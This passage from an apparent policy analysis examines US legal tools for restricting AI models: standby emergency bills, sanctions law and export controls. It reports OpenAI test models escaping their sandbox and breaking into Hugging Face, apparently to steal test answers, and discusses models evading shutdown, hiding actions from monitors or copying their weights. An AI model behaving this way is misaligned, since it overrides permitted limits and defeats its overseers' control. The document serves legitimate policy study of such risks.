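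Reform of emergency powers in general has also stalled despite broad support. According to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Brennan Center and R Street signed a letter calling for reform in October 2024. House and Senate committees then approved, with only one vote against, a bill that would have ended emergencies after 30 days unless Congress voted to keep them. The bill never became law, and nobody reintroduced it in the next Congress.

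## The view that Congress should grant emergency powers in advance

Some people accept both sides' criticisms, that Congress is too slow to write a law during a crisis and that a President who improvises with old statutes has too few limits. They favor standby authority, which Congress grants in advance and officials can use only when a defined emergency occurs. Congress would set the trigger, limits and appeals process without the pressure of a crisis, and officials could still act within hours.

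### Ackerman's escalating majorities

The best-known design comes from "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), a paper on terrorism by Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale. Ackerman expected more large attacks and feared that politicians would respond to each one with new permanent limits on civil liberties. He proposed a statute giving the government extraordinary powers only for short periods after an attack, such as the power to detain suspects on less evidence than usual.

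The President could act alone for a week or two while Congress considered the matter. The powers would then lapse unless a majority of each house voted to continue them for two months. A second two-month extension would require 60 percent of each house, a third 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent. After a little over six months, 21 senators could therefore end the emergency. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension of a state of emergency needs a majority and later ones need 60 percent.

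This design reverses the default in the National Emergencies Act, under which emergencies continue unless Congress stops them. Congress can end the emergency by doing nothing, so Posner and Vermeule's point that laws requiring Congress to act against the President become ineffective applies much less here. The design's legal weakness is that one Congress can't bind the next. A simple majority and a willing President could repeal the 80 percent rule by ordinary legislation, although they would have to do it in public.

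How well the idea suits AI depends on the restriction. The June 2026 order lasted 18 days, so each house would have had to vote on it at most once. A company can often patch a hosted model's safeguards in weeks, so letting an order expire early does little harm. However, if an order against publishing a model's weights lapses because 21 senators object, the developer can publish them, and that can't be undone. Ackerman could reply that a danger lasting more than six months needs an ordinary law, but Congress may not have passed one by then.

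### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, during a test of how well they could hack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that it had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke in, apparently to steal the answers to the test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity, and OpenAI later deactivated the prototype.

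Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, cites the break-in and the June order against Anthropic as the two problems the bill addresses. But the break-in can't have inspired the drafting. The draft is dated July 13, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, three days before Hugging Face reported the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its models as the cause. The sponsors used the incident as a vivid example for a bill they had already written, which may be why the bill fits it badly.

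Lieu's case for standby authority relies more on the June order. He wrote that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure" and complained that officials had no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a shutdown felt worldwide.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply only to companies that meet all three of its conditions. A company must operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices, offer that system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use would be exempt.

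Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, could order them to use it after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
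- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Its developer or operator loses control of it, meaning that it pursues a goal they didn't intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

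Before issuing an order, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so it could range from suspending a single account to shutting down the whole system. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then check.

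A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations involving an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company that barely met the revenue threshold would owe a year's revenue from the system after 25 days. The department could impose fines only after notice and a hearing, but few companies would want to risk them.

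### Dangers the bill might miss

An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because developers provoke bad behavior in tests so they can fix it, and they might test less if every bad result could lead to a shutdown order. But the Hugging Face break-in began in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the incident didn't count.

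The government would have a good answer, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and a model inside another company's servers is no longer in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so officials would have to decide whether that phrase applied while the attack was still going on.

The bill also may not cover the prototype. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes, the bill covers systems that companies offer to third parties, and OpenAI had not released the prototype. The Secretary could update by rule which companies and systems the bill covers, but not what counts as an incident, so only Congress could remove the testing exclusion.

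The June order probably falls outside the bill too. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. That sounds a lot like testing. A jailbroken model is also doing what its user asks, which isn't clearly a loss of control. More importantly, the Secretary could issue an order only after an incident had occurred. Officials who learned of a dangerous flaw before anyone had exploited it would have to wait or go back to export controls.

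The revenue test could also exclude new models, whose dangers officials know least about. A model released this year earned nothing last year, so if each model counts as a separate system, its developer wouldn't be covered for that model until the following year at the earliest. A court might instead treat a company's successive models as one system, and the Secretary could clarify the definition by rule.

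The bill is too broad in other ways. It sets no minimum level of harm for cases where a system hides an action or pursues an unintended goal, so an AI agent that avoided a monitoring tool to finish a routine task more quickly might qualify. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, but the Secretary would be the first to judge what was proportionate.

The orders would also have no expiry date, so the bill lacks the central feature of Ackerman's design. They would last until the Secretary withdrew them or a court overturned them.

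### Copies and users outside the company

A kill switch works only on computers that the company controls. If a thief steals the weights, or a model copies itself to a rented server, the copy will keep running even after the company shuts down its own service. The Secretary could order only "the covered entity at issue" to act, and whoever was running the copy would almost certainly not have earned $500 million from it. The bill treats a model's unauthorized access to its own weights as a loss of control, but gives the Secretary no clear power over a cloud provider or stranger hosting those weights.

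Open-weight models pose a similar problem. A developer that only publishes weights for download may not be offering the model through a "hosted service, or other similar mechanism". When updating the definitions, the Secretary would have to consider how companies release weights, so a rule might cover such developers. Even then, the developers couldn't switch off copies that other people had downloaded.

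The bill gives an express right to seek review only to the company under an order. A hospital that depended on the model, or a smaller firm that had built its product on it, would have to find another legal route, and a court might conclude that Congress had meant to exclude them. This would matter most if the company preferred to settle with the government, because its customers would lose access and the only party with an express right to challenge the order would not want to use it.

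### The FRONTIER Act

A rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), deals with many of these problems. Its lead sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Most of the bill concerns safety plans, incident reports and independent audits, but one section would create a standby power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

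| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | A present or impending risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from listed causes |
| Models | Over $100 million of computing power, and at least $500 million in revenue the year before | More than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, with no minimum revenue |
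| Models used only inside the company | Not clearly covered | Covered |
| Expiry | None | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, which the Secretary can renew |
| Court review | D.C. Circuit, if the company files within 60 days | Federal district court in Washington, generally only after a final order |
| Maximum fine | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

The Secretary would begin by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before doing so, the Secretary would give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. In that case the Secretary would have to explain the decision in writing and offer that chance afterwards. The company could apply within ten days for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show the evidence and justify the order. The Secretary couldn't issue the same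 provisional order again unless the facts had changed materially.

A final order requires written findings. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only by finding each time that the danger still existed. These findings give critics specific claims to challenge. This limit is still much weaker than Ackerman's escalator, because the same official could keep renewing the order without a vote in Congress.

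Under this bill, courts generally couldn't review an order while it was provisional, so the whole 18-day episode in June could have begun and ended without judicial review.

The FRONTIER Act is based on risk and covers internal use, so it would have applied to OpenAI's prototype. But its high threshold would have been difficult to meet. OpenAI's account of the break-in describes nothing close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the Secretary would have had to argue that a model capable of that attack might soon carry out a far worse one.

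Orders would also apply to modified versions of a restricted model and, unless the order said otherwise, to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. They would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. A stranger running a stolen or downloaded copy probably isn't acting in concert with the developer, so neither bill clearly solves the problem of copies run by outsiders.

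The FRONTIER Act's most important provision may be one that would limit existing executive power. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the emergency section would be the only means by which any federal official could restrict an advanced model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An export-control letter issued on that ground would then conflict with a statute, putting the President in Justice Jackson's weakest category of presidential power. Officials could still try to use another ground, such as keeping technology from a foreign military. The AI Kill Switch Act has no exclusivity clause, so it would add a new power and leave the old ones available.

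### Amodei's proposals

Amodei proposed a broader power in June, shortly before the government acted against Anthropic. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares advanced models to airplanes. Independent testers would examine them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks.

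Anthropic's accompanying policy framework is more tentative. Anthropic (2026) offers a menu of ways to keep an agency from abusing the power:

- The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a failure to complete the required tests or a finding by independent evaluators that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. It couldn't rely on its own assessment of the danger.
- It would have to treat models with equivalent capabilities alike.
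- It would have to sue to get a restriction. If catastrophe were imminent, it could restrict the model first, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

The last of these resembles Ackerman's plan with a judge in place of Congress. It would probably suit a dispute about one model better, since a judge can examine technical evidence and hear both sides, while few members of Congress would have time to. But the rule against relying on the agency's own assessment would be risky in an emergency. If someone discovered a jailbreak, officials who wanted to act the next day might have to wait for an evaluator to confirm the danger.

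In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in late November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI with little human involvement), and control over the pace of development. He still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. The proposed measures would mostly operate before an incident, but they could also make an emergency order more accurate. An evaluator embedded at Anthropic in June might have been able to tell officials how serious the jailbreak was.

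### Where the bills stand

Neither bill has become law. In late November, Broadband Breakfast reported that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Rep. Ted Lieu had been pressing for it since August, when his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) quoted him warning that advanced models were already hacking other companies. He now wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If it doesn't pass by then, it expires and he will have to reintroduce it.

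He would be in a better position to do so. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on November 18. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will control both houses from January. President Trump could still veto either bill. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says Amodei's ideas have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

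The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on July 23. A dispute about state laws may hold it up. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas, including audits and incident reporting. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. On November 19, Trahan outlined a revision that would let states keep more protective laws, but she hadn't yet published the text. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't stop states from regulating AI, so it may be easier to pass on its own.

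So far this record supports Posner and Vermeule, who thought legislators would have little reason to prepare for an emergency. Congress has passed neither bill, even after two incidents in two months, although each has sponsors from both parties.

### Whether officials would overuse a ready power

The main objection to standby authority is that officials will use a power more often if they have it ready. Charles (2026) warned in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". That exaggerates, since the Secretary would have to identify an incident and defend the order in court, but the underlying fear is reasonable. Jackson worried in 1952 that emergency powers would encourage emergencies, and Goitein's research shows Presidents using statutory powers when there was no sudden crisis. An official who could stop a company's main product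 might also get concessions just by threatening to do so, which would leave no order for a court to review.

Supporters can reply that officials already have a power they can use quickly. In June they switched off two models by sending a letter, under a statute that does not define an AI emergency or set a fixed end date for the order. A new statute could make such orders harder to abuse by requiring evidence, an explanation and a deadline.

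This reply is good only if the new power replaces the old ones. Otherwise, officials can choose whichever statute has the fewest limits, and a careful new law may just give them another option. The FRONTIER Act largely meets this condition, and its orders expire. The AI Kill Switch Act would need an expiry date, a clause making it the only route, and a minimum level of harm for its vaguest triggers. Its sponsors could add all three and still let officials act within hours.

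## Whether sanctions law can reach AI models, computing and payments

Until Congress passes a standby law, officials who want to freeze someone's money or cut off their rented servers will probably start with IEEPA, the statute behind most US sanctions. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it was the only or main statute behind 65 of the 71 emergencies that Presidents had declared under the National Emergencies Act by 2024. But Congress wrote IEEPA for threats from abroad, which causes most of the difficulty in applying it to AI.

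### How IEEPA works

Sections 1701 and 1702 of the United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter set three conditions:

1. There is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US national security, foreign policy or the economy, and it has its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States".
2. The President has declared a national emergency about that particular threat. A new threat needs a new declaration.
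3. The order concerns property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals "has any interest", and either the property or the person dealing in it is under US jurisdiction.

The President can then block, regulate or prohibit almost anything anyone might do with the property, including using, transferring or exporting it. A separate clause covers payments through banks, but only to the extent that they involve a foreign interest. An AI incident could easily meet the first condition but not the third. For example, a foreign hacker might use an American company's model without owning any part of it.

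The President has to consult Congress before using these powers "in every possible instance" and report to it immediately afterwards, explaining why the threat counts as foreign, but doesn't need its approval. Anyone who violates an order faces a civil fine of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, before adjustments for inflation. Willful violators can go to prison for 20 years. The statute also protects people who comply in good faith from lawsuits over their compliance, so a bank or cloud provider has little reason to hesitate.

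Officials may not need a new emergency declaration. President Obama declared an emergency in 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad, and as long as Presidents keep renewing it, the Treasury can use it to sanction a foreign group that attacks a power grid with the help of AI.

### How OFAC freezes someone's property

An executive order under IEEPA describes the conduct that justifies sanctions, and OFAC decides who fits the description. President Obama's 2015 order covers people who are responsible for certain cyberattacks or materially assist them. President Trump limited it to foreign persons in June 2025. Once OFAC has assembled its evidence, it adds the target to its list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons. Anyone in the United States who holds the target's property must then freeze it.

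OFAC's listings take effect as soon as it issues them, and banks routinely screen their customers against the list. Preparing a listing takes longer, because OFAC has to identify the target and gather evidence that will stand up in court. But IEEPA lets the President block property "during the pendency of an investigation", so officials could freeze an account on the day of an attack and finish the case against its owner later.

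A listed party can respond in several ways, although the freeze normally stays in place in the meantime. It can ask OFAC for a license to make a particular payment. It can also petition for removal from the list by arguing that OFAC had too little basis for adding it or that circumstances have changed. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative* describes an online portal for these petitions that opened on June 29, 2026. The party can also sue under the APA, but the government may show classified evidence to the judge alone.

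Names can stay on the list for decades. When the Treasury announced in 2026 that it was removing 84 people and entities, some of the people had died, some of the entities no longer existed, and some of the listings were more than 20 years old. The Treasury deserves some credit for removing them, but their long stay on the list supports Goitein's complaint that emergency measures outlast their cause.

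### Whether OFAC could list an AI system

OFAC sanctions people and organizations, and an AI model is neither. To sanction a model directly, OFAC would have to argue either that the model is part of a foreign organization or that it is a foreign person's property. OFAC made both arguments about the software Tornado Cash, and that case is the best available guide to how courts might treat AI.

Tornado Cash hides the source of cryptocurrency. A user deposits a standard amount, such as 100 ether, in a pool with other people's money, receives a key, and later uses it to withdraw the same amount to a new wallet. Observers can't tell which deposit funded which withdrawal. One of the people who later sued had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. The Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organization, used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency.

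The pools run on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that act automatically when somebody sends them money. The developers could originally change these programs, but in 2020 they gave up that ability for at least twenty of them, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Since then, nobody has been able to alter, remove or switch off those programs.

OFAC listed Tornado Cash in August 2022. It treated the project as an organization run by the holders of a digital token, and the project's programs as the organization's property. Six users sued and lost in the trial court, but the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi reversed in November 2024. Judge Don Willett (2024) wrote in *Van Loon v. Treasury* that property must be "capable of being owned", and that ownership involves at least some control. Nobody controlled these programs or could keep anyone else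 from using them.

OFAC's own regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". After Loper Bright, the court gave this definition no special weight, and it thought the government would lose under it anyway. It reasoned that a contract needs two parties, and these programs had no second party. It also considered the programs a tool for providing a service rather than a service. The trial judge had compared them to a vending machine, but Willett replied that a vending machine, unlike these programs, has an owner who can unplug it.

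The sanctions hadn't stopped the programs either, and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. Law-abiding Americans bore much of the burden, since anyone could send them cryptocurrency through Tornado Cash without their consent and expose them to liability.

Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) recounts that the Treasury chose not to appeal. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list on March 21, 2025, then argued that the lawsuit was over because the users had everything they wanted. The users insisted on a judgment anyway, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*. In April, the trial judge ruled the listing unlawful and barred the government from enforcing it, as MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025) reported. A second appeals court dismissed a similar case in July at both sides' request, according to Foley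 & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers*. Judges elsewhere therefore remain free to disagree with Willett.

The Tornado Cash ruling gives AI models limited protection, because they run on computers that somebody can usually shut down. Anthropic owns its hosted models and can switch them off, as it did in June. Open weights are more like Tornado Cash in that a developer can't recall them after people have downloaded them, but everyone who has a copy controls that copy and can delete it. Even if a model copied itself to a rented server, the cloud provider could shut the server down. Willett's reasoning would help a model's defenders most if the model ran on a blockchain or some other system that nobody could stop.

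The government would find it harder to show a foreign interest. Being dangerous doesn't make an American company's model foreign property. Software has no nationality, so a model that nobody was directing would be hard to describe as a foreign person. The appeals court didn't decide whether Tornado Cash was an organization that OFAC could list, so the government could still argue that a group of people running an AI system is one, though it could then simply list the people.

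The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can list developers even when it can't list their software. Its *Notice of OFAC Sanctions Action* (2025) removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list but kept Roman Semenov, one of its Russian developers. OFAC dropped the cyberattack grounds for listing him and kept those related to North Korea. The Center for American Progress points to section 1708(b), which would suit a theft of model weights. It lets the President block the property of foreign persons who steal American technology through cyber espionage or benefit from the theft. That could cut the thieves off from their US bank accounts, but they would still have the weights.

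### The Berman Amendment and the TikTok ban

Some things are exempt from IEEPA even when they are plainly foreign. The Berman Amendment bars the President from regulating or prohibiting, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials, including commercial material, in any format. Its examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds. Another exception covers personal communications that don't transfer anything of value.

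Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020 showed how much these exceptions can block. In August he ordered the Commerce Department to choose which transactions with the app's Chinese owner to prohibit, and it published five bans on September 18. One barred app stores from distributing or updating TikTok after September 27. The other four, effective November 12, barred American companies from hosting it, speeding up delivery of its content, or arranging direct internet connections for it, and barred other software from using its code. Officials trying to take a foreign AI service offline would want similar bans.

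TikTok sued on the day Commerce published the bans. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, Judge Carl Nichols (2020) blocked the app store ban on September 27, hours before it was due to start. The government had argued that it was only regulating deals between businesses and that users could still post what they liked. Nichols thought this ignored the word "indirectly" in the statute. He reasoned that users' videos, photographs and news were informational materials, and that the bans were meant to reduce the number of American users to zero.

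The government also argued that Congress couldn't have meant to let a foreign power dominate the country's data services just because they carried information. This worry is reasonable, and would be more serious for a dangerous AI service than for a video app, but it is mainly a reason for Congress to change the exception. Nichols also found that the bans probably violated the exception for personal communications, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

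Another federal judge, Wendy Beetlestone, blocked the bans in a separate lawsuit. She too relied on Congress's deliberate use of "indirectly", according to ASIL Insights (2021). In December, Nichols blocked the remaining bans, including the one on hosting. He also said that Commerce had probably broken the APA by failing to consider workable alternatives, according to *Another Court Loss for President's TikTok Ban, Questions Loom About the Future*. In 2024, Congress passed a separate statute aimed at TikTok.

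About a week before Nichols's first ruling, a federal judge in California blocked a similar ban on the Chinese messaging app WeChat because it raised serious First Amendment questions. The ban would have closed the main place where many Chinese-speaking Americans talked to one another. An AI order that complied with the Berman Amendment could still be blocked on constitutional grounds.

### Model outputs and weights

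A model's answers look a lot like informational materials, since they are mostly text, images and code. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the company Legion Legaltech made this argument in a lawsuit against the June 2026 order. The order rested on export control law, which doesn't contain the Berman Amendment, so the argument would be more useful against an order under IEEPA.

The government's best reply is that a model's answer doesn't exist until a user asks for it. OFAC's sanctions rules exempt informational materials that already exist, and writing something new for a customer is more like a service. OFAC's Russia sanctions already prohibit some cloud-based services. But a news agency's customers also pay for stories that nobody has written yet, and Congress listed news wire feeds among the materials it wanted to protect. Judges, who no longer have to defer to OFAC, might find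 this comparison persuasive.

Weights exist before anyone exports them, so the government would need another argument. It could say that weights are more like a machine than a book, because nobody reads them and they only control what a computer does. The amendment's examples are nearly all things that people read, look at or listen to, and judges often interpret a general word by the examples around it, as Willett did with OFAC's definition of property. A challenger would answer that the statute covers "any information" in any format. The Institute for Law & AI considered the question unsettled in 2024.

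The Berman Amendment doesn't protect exports that the government already controls on certain grounds, such as national security. Model weights could therefore lose their protection if officials put them under export control first. But if the Trump administration did this by bringing back the rescinded rule that would have controlled weights, it would have much less need for IEEPA.

Sanctions law may also be harder to apply to open weights. *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey 2025), by a Marine Corps lawyer, argues that IEEPA doesn't cover free downloads because they involve no transaction. Massey writes that the Chinese company Huawei could download models from Hugging Face even though it is on a US export blacklist. He may be reading the statute too narrowly, since it also covers a "transfer" or "exportation" of property, and a download could be either. The Berman Amendment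 looks like the more serious obstacle to restricting these downloads.

### Foreign technology and rented computing

Two executive orders apply IEEPA to computing. Trump signed Executive Order 13873 in May 2019, declaring an emergency over technology from companies that foreign adversaries own, control or have jurisdiction over. The Commerce Department can prohibit Americans from acquiring or using such technology when it poses an undue or unacceptable risk. The department's rules list China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro regime in Venezuela as adversaries. The TikTok bans relied on this emergency.

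President Biden later built on the order to protect Americans' data, and the 2026 Harvard Law Review essay still treated it as a possible basis for restricting AI. It would fit best if Americans were using a dangerous Chinese model on Chinese servers. According to the essay, it is a poor basis for action like that taken against Anthropic, because the order's purpose is to keep foreign technology out of the United States, and Anthropic was supplying American technology to foreigners.

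Executive Order 13984 deals with American cloud companies. Trump signed it in January 2021, the day before he left office, to make them find out who their foreign customers are. A company can't cut off a foreign hacking group that has rented its servers under a false name. Biden extended the idea to AI in his 2023 order, and Commerce proposed a rule on January 29, 2024. As the Institute for Law & AI describes it, the rule would impose two duties on cloud providers:

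- They would verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records about them, and make sure that foreign companies reselling their services did the same.
- They would report any deal with a foreign customer that could lead to the training of an advanced model capable of helping with cyberattacks.

Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 removed one of the rule's legal bases, especially for the reports on AI training. It didn't affect the 2021 order, which supports the identity checks. The rule is only proposed, so providers won't have to follow it unless Commerce issues a final version. Commerce could try to do that quickly after an incident by claiming good cause. But a large provider couldn't verify its foreign customers within hours, so the checks wouldn't be much use during the incident unless they were already running.

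Once a provider knows that a customer is foreign, the government has a fairly strong position under IEEPA. The customer's contract for computing power is property with a foreign interest in it, at least under OFAC's definition. Courts could still block restrictions on computing, as the ruling against the ban on hosting TikTok shows, but that ruling may not apply to every server. Judge Nichols distinguished an earlier case, *Walsh v. Brady*, in which an importer of Cuban posters complained that limits on travel to Cuba hurt his trade. The appeals court had decided that the travel limits were too remote from the posters to count as a restriction on importing them.

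Renting chips to a group that uses them for hacking seems closer to the travel in *Walsh* than to TikTok, while hosting a chatbot for millions of people seems closer to TikTok. The government shouldn't rely on *Walsh* too heavily, though, because that court deferred to the Treasury's reading of the law, and courts today would not.

The government's legal authority is strongest over money. Under a Treasury rule based on IEEPA, which took effect in January 2025, Americans can't make certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The threshold is 10²⁴ for systems trained mainly on biological data. The rule defines a class of AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, as an emergency order might, but it works by restricting American investment in foreign companies.

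### Foreign attackers and American incidents

IEEPA is most useful when officials can name a foreign attacker. If officials had known who was in the Chinese group they reportedly suspected of using Mythos, OFAC could have put them on its sanctions list. Anthropic would then have had to close their accounts and banks would have had to freeze their money, while everyone else kept using the model. This would have been much narrower than the June order, but it would not have stopped anyone else from using the jailbreak.

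The President could in theory issue a broader IEEPA order against foreign use of one model. The statute lets the President act by "instructions, licenses, or otherwise", which could include a letter to one company. But the Harvard Law Review essay notes that OFAC has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter that Commerce sent, and the Berman Amendment would give the company a defense that export control law does not. These differences may help explain why the administration chose export controls.

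Sanctions can apply to some Americans. In 2001 the Treasury froze the assets of the Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity, for supporting the Palestinian group Hamas, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2003. An American who rented servers on behalf of a sanctioned foreign group could expect similar treatment. In both examples, however, the government can point to a foreign organization that the American party supported or acted for.

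IEEPA is weakest when the model, the host and the user are all American. The July break-in at Hugging Face is an example. OpenAI is an American company and Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York. As OpenAI described the incident, no foreign group was involved, so the President would have struggled to show either a foreign threat or a foreign interest in the property.

The Center for American Progress suggested a way around this in 2024. Advanced models depend on chips made abroad, so the government could explore whether a dangerous American model has its source "in substantial part" outside the United States. This argument is weak because the danger comes from what the model does, and would be the same if the chips were made in Arizona. The argument also addresses only the source of the threat, not whether a foreign party has an interest in the property. A foreign manufacturer that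 has sold its chips normally has no remaining interest in them, let alone in a model trained on them.

If courts accepted this argument, the President could use IEEPA on almost any computer in the country. Judges would probably want clearer authorization from Congress before allowing a power that broad. They have been examining the statute closely, and the Supreme Court applied section 1702 in its February 2026 tariff ruling, the most recent of 120 decisions in OpenJurist's *50 U.S.C. § 1702*.

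Foreign shareholders or subscribers would strengthen the government's argument about property, since the statute covers "any interest". But the government would still have to show that the threat came largely from abroad. Even then, an order aimed at foreign subscribers would leave the model available to Americans, including any who had caused the incident.

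## Whether export controls can cut off access to a model

Export controls avoid the main problem with sanctions because the government doesn't have to find a foreign interest in the property. It only has to show that an item is going to a foreign country or a foreign person, and the large AI services have customers worldwide. It is harder to determine what those customers receive from a hosted model.

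### How export controls work

Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) explains that Congress passed ECRA in August 2018 to give the export regulations a permanent basis. The previous export statute had lapsed in 1994. For most of the next 24 years, Presidents kept the regulations in force through executive orders under IEEPA, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. They were therefore using an emergency statute to support an ordinary licensing system, which is the sort of drift Goitein criticizes. Since 2018, Commerce hasn't needed a declared emergency to control exports.

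The EAR restrict exports in three main ways:

- The Commerce Control List gives each sensitive type of item a classification number, which helps determine which countries it can go to without a license. Most unlisted items can go to most places freely.
- End-user controls restrict exports to particular organizations. For example, BIS put the Chinese chip company Cambricon on its Entity List for allegedly seeking American technology to help China's military.
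- End-use controls apply to any item, listed or not, if the exporter knows that it will help somebody build missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Being aware of a high probability counts as knowing, and so does deliberately avoiding the facts.

Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. U.S. permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. A company may therefore need a license to share the technology with a Chinese engineer on a temporary visa, but not with a Chinese engineer who has a green card.

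BIS can also tell a company in an "is informed" letter that a particular transaction is risky. The company then needs a license even for an item that isn't on the list. During the Biden administration, CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, suggested using these letters for AI. For example, if a foreign company planned to pass an American model to a missile developer, BIS could tell the company that it needed a license and then probably refuse one. That example involves giving a copy of a model to a known recipient, and the letters BIS sent the chipmaker NVIDIA in 2025 similarly concerned particular products going to China. The letter BIS sent Anthropic in June 2026 was different because no customer received a copy of the model.

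### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer dates Mythos 5 to April, but it has probably confused the model with an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic's own date is more reliable. Fable 5's extra safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity.

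Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Its license requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer, and no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

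Applying for a license probably would not have helped, because BIS applies a presumption of denial to applications under the regulation it cited. Anthropic negotiated instead. During the negotiations, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18. In their letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked which statutes he had relied on, which evaluators had taken part, and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Two of them, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, introduced the rival bills for standby powers a month later.

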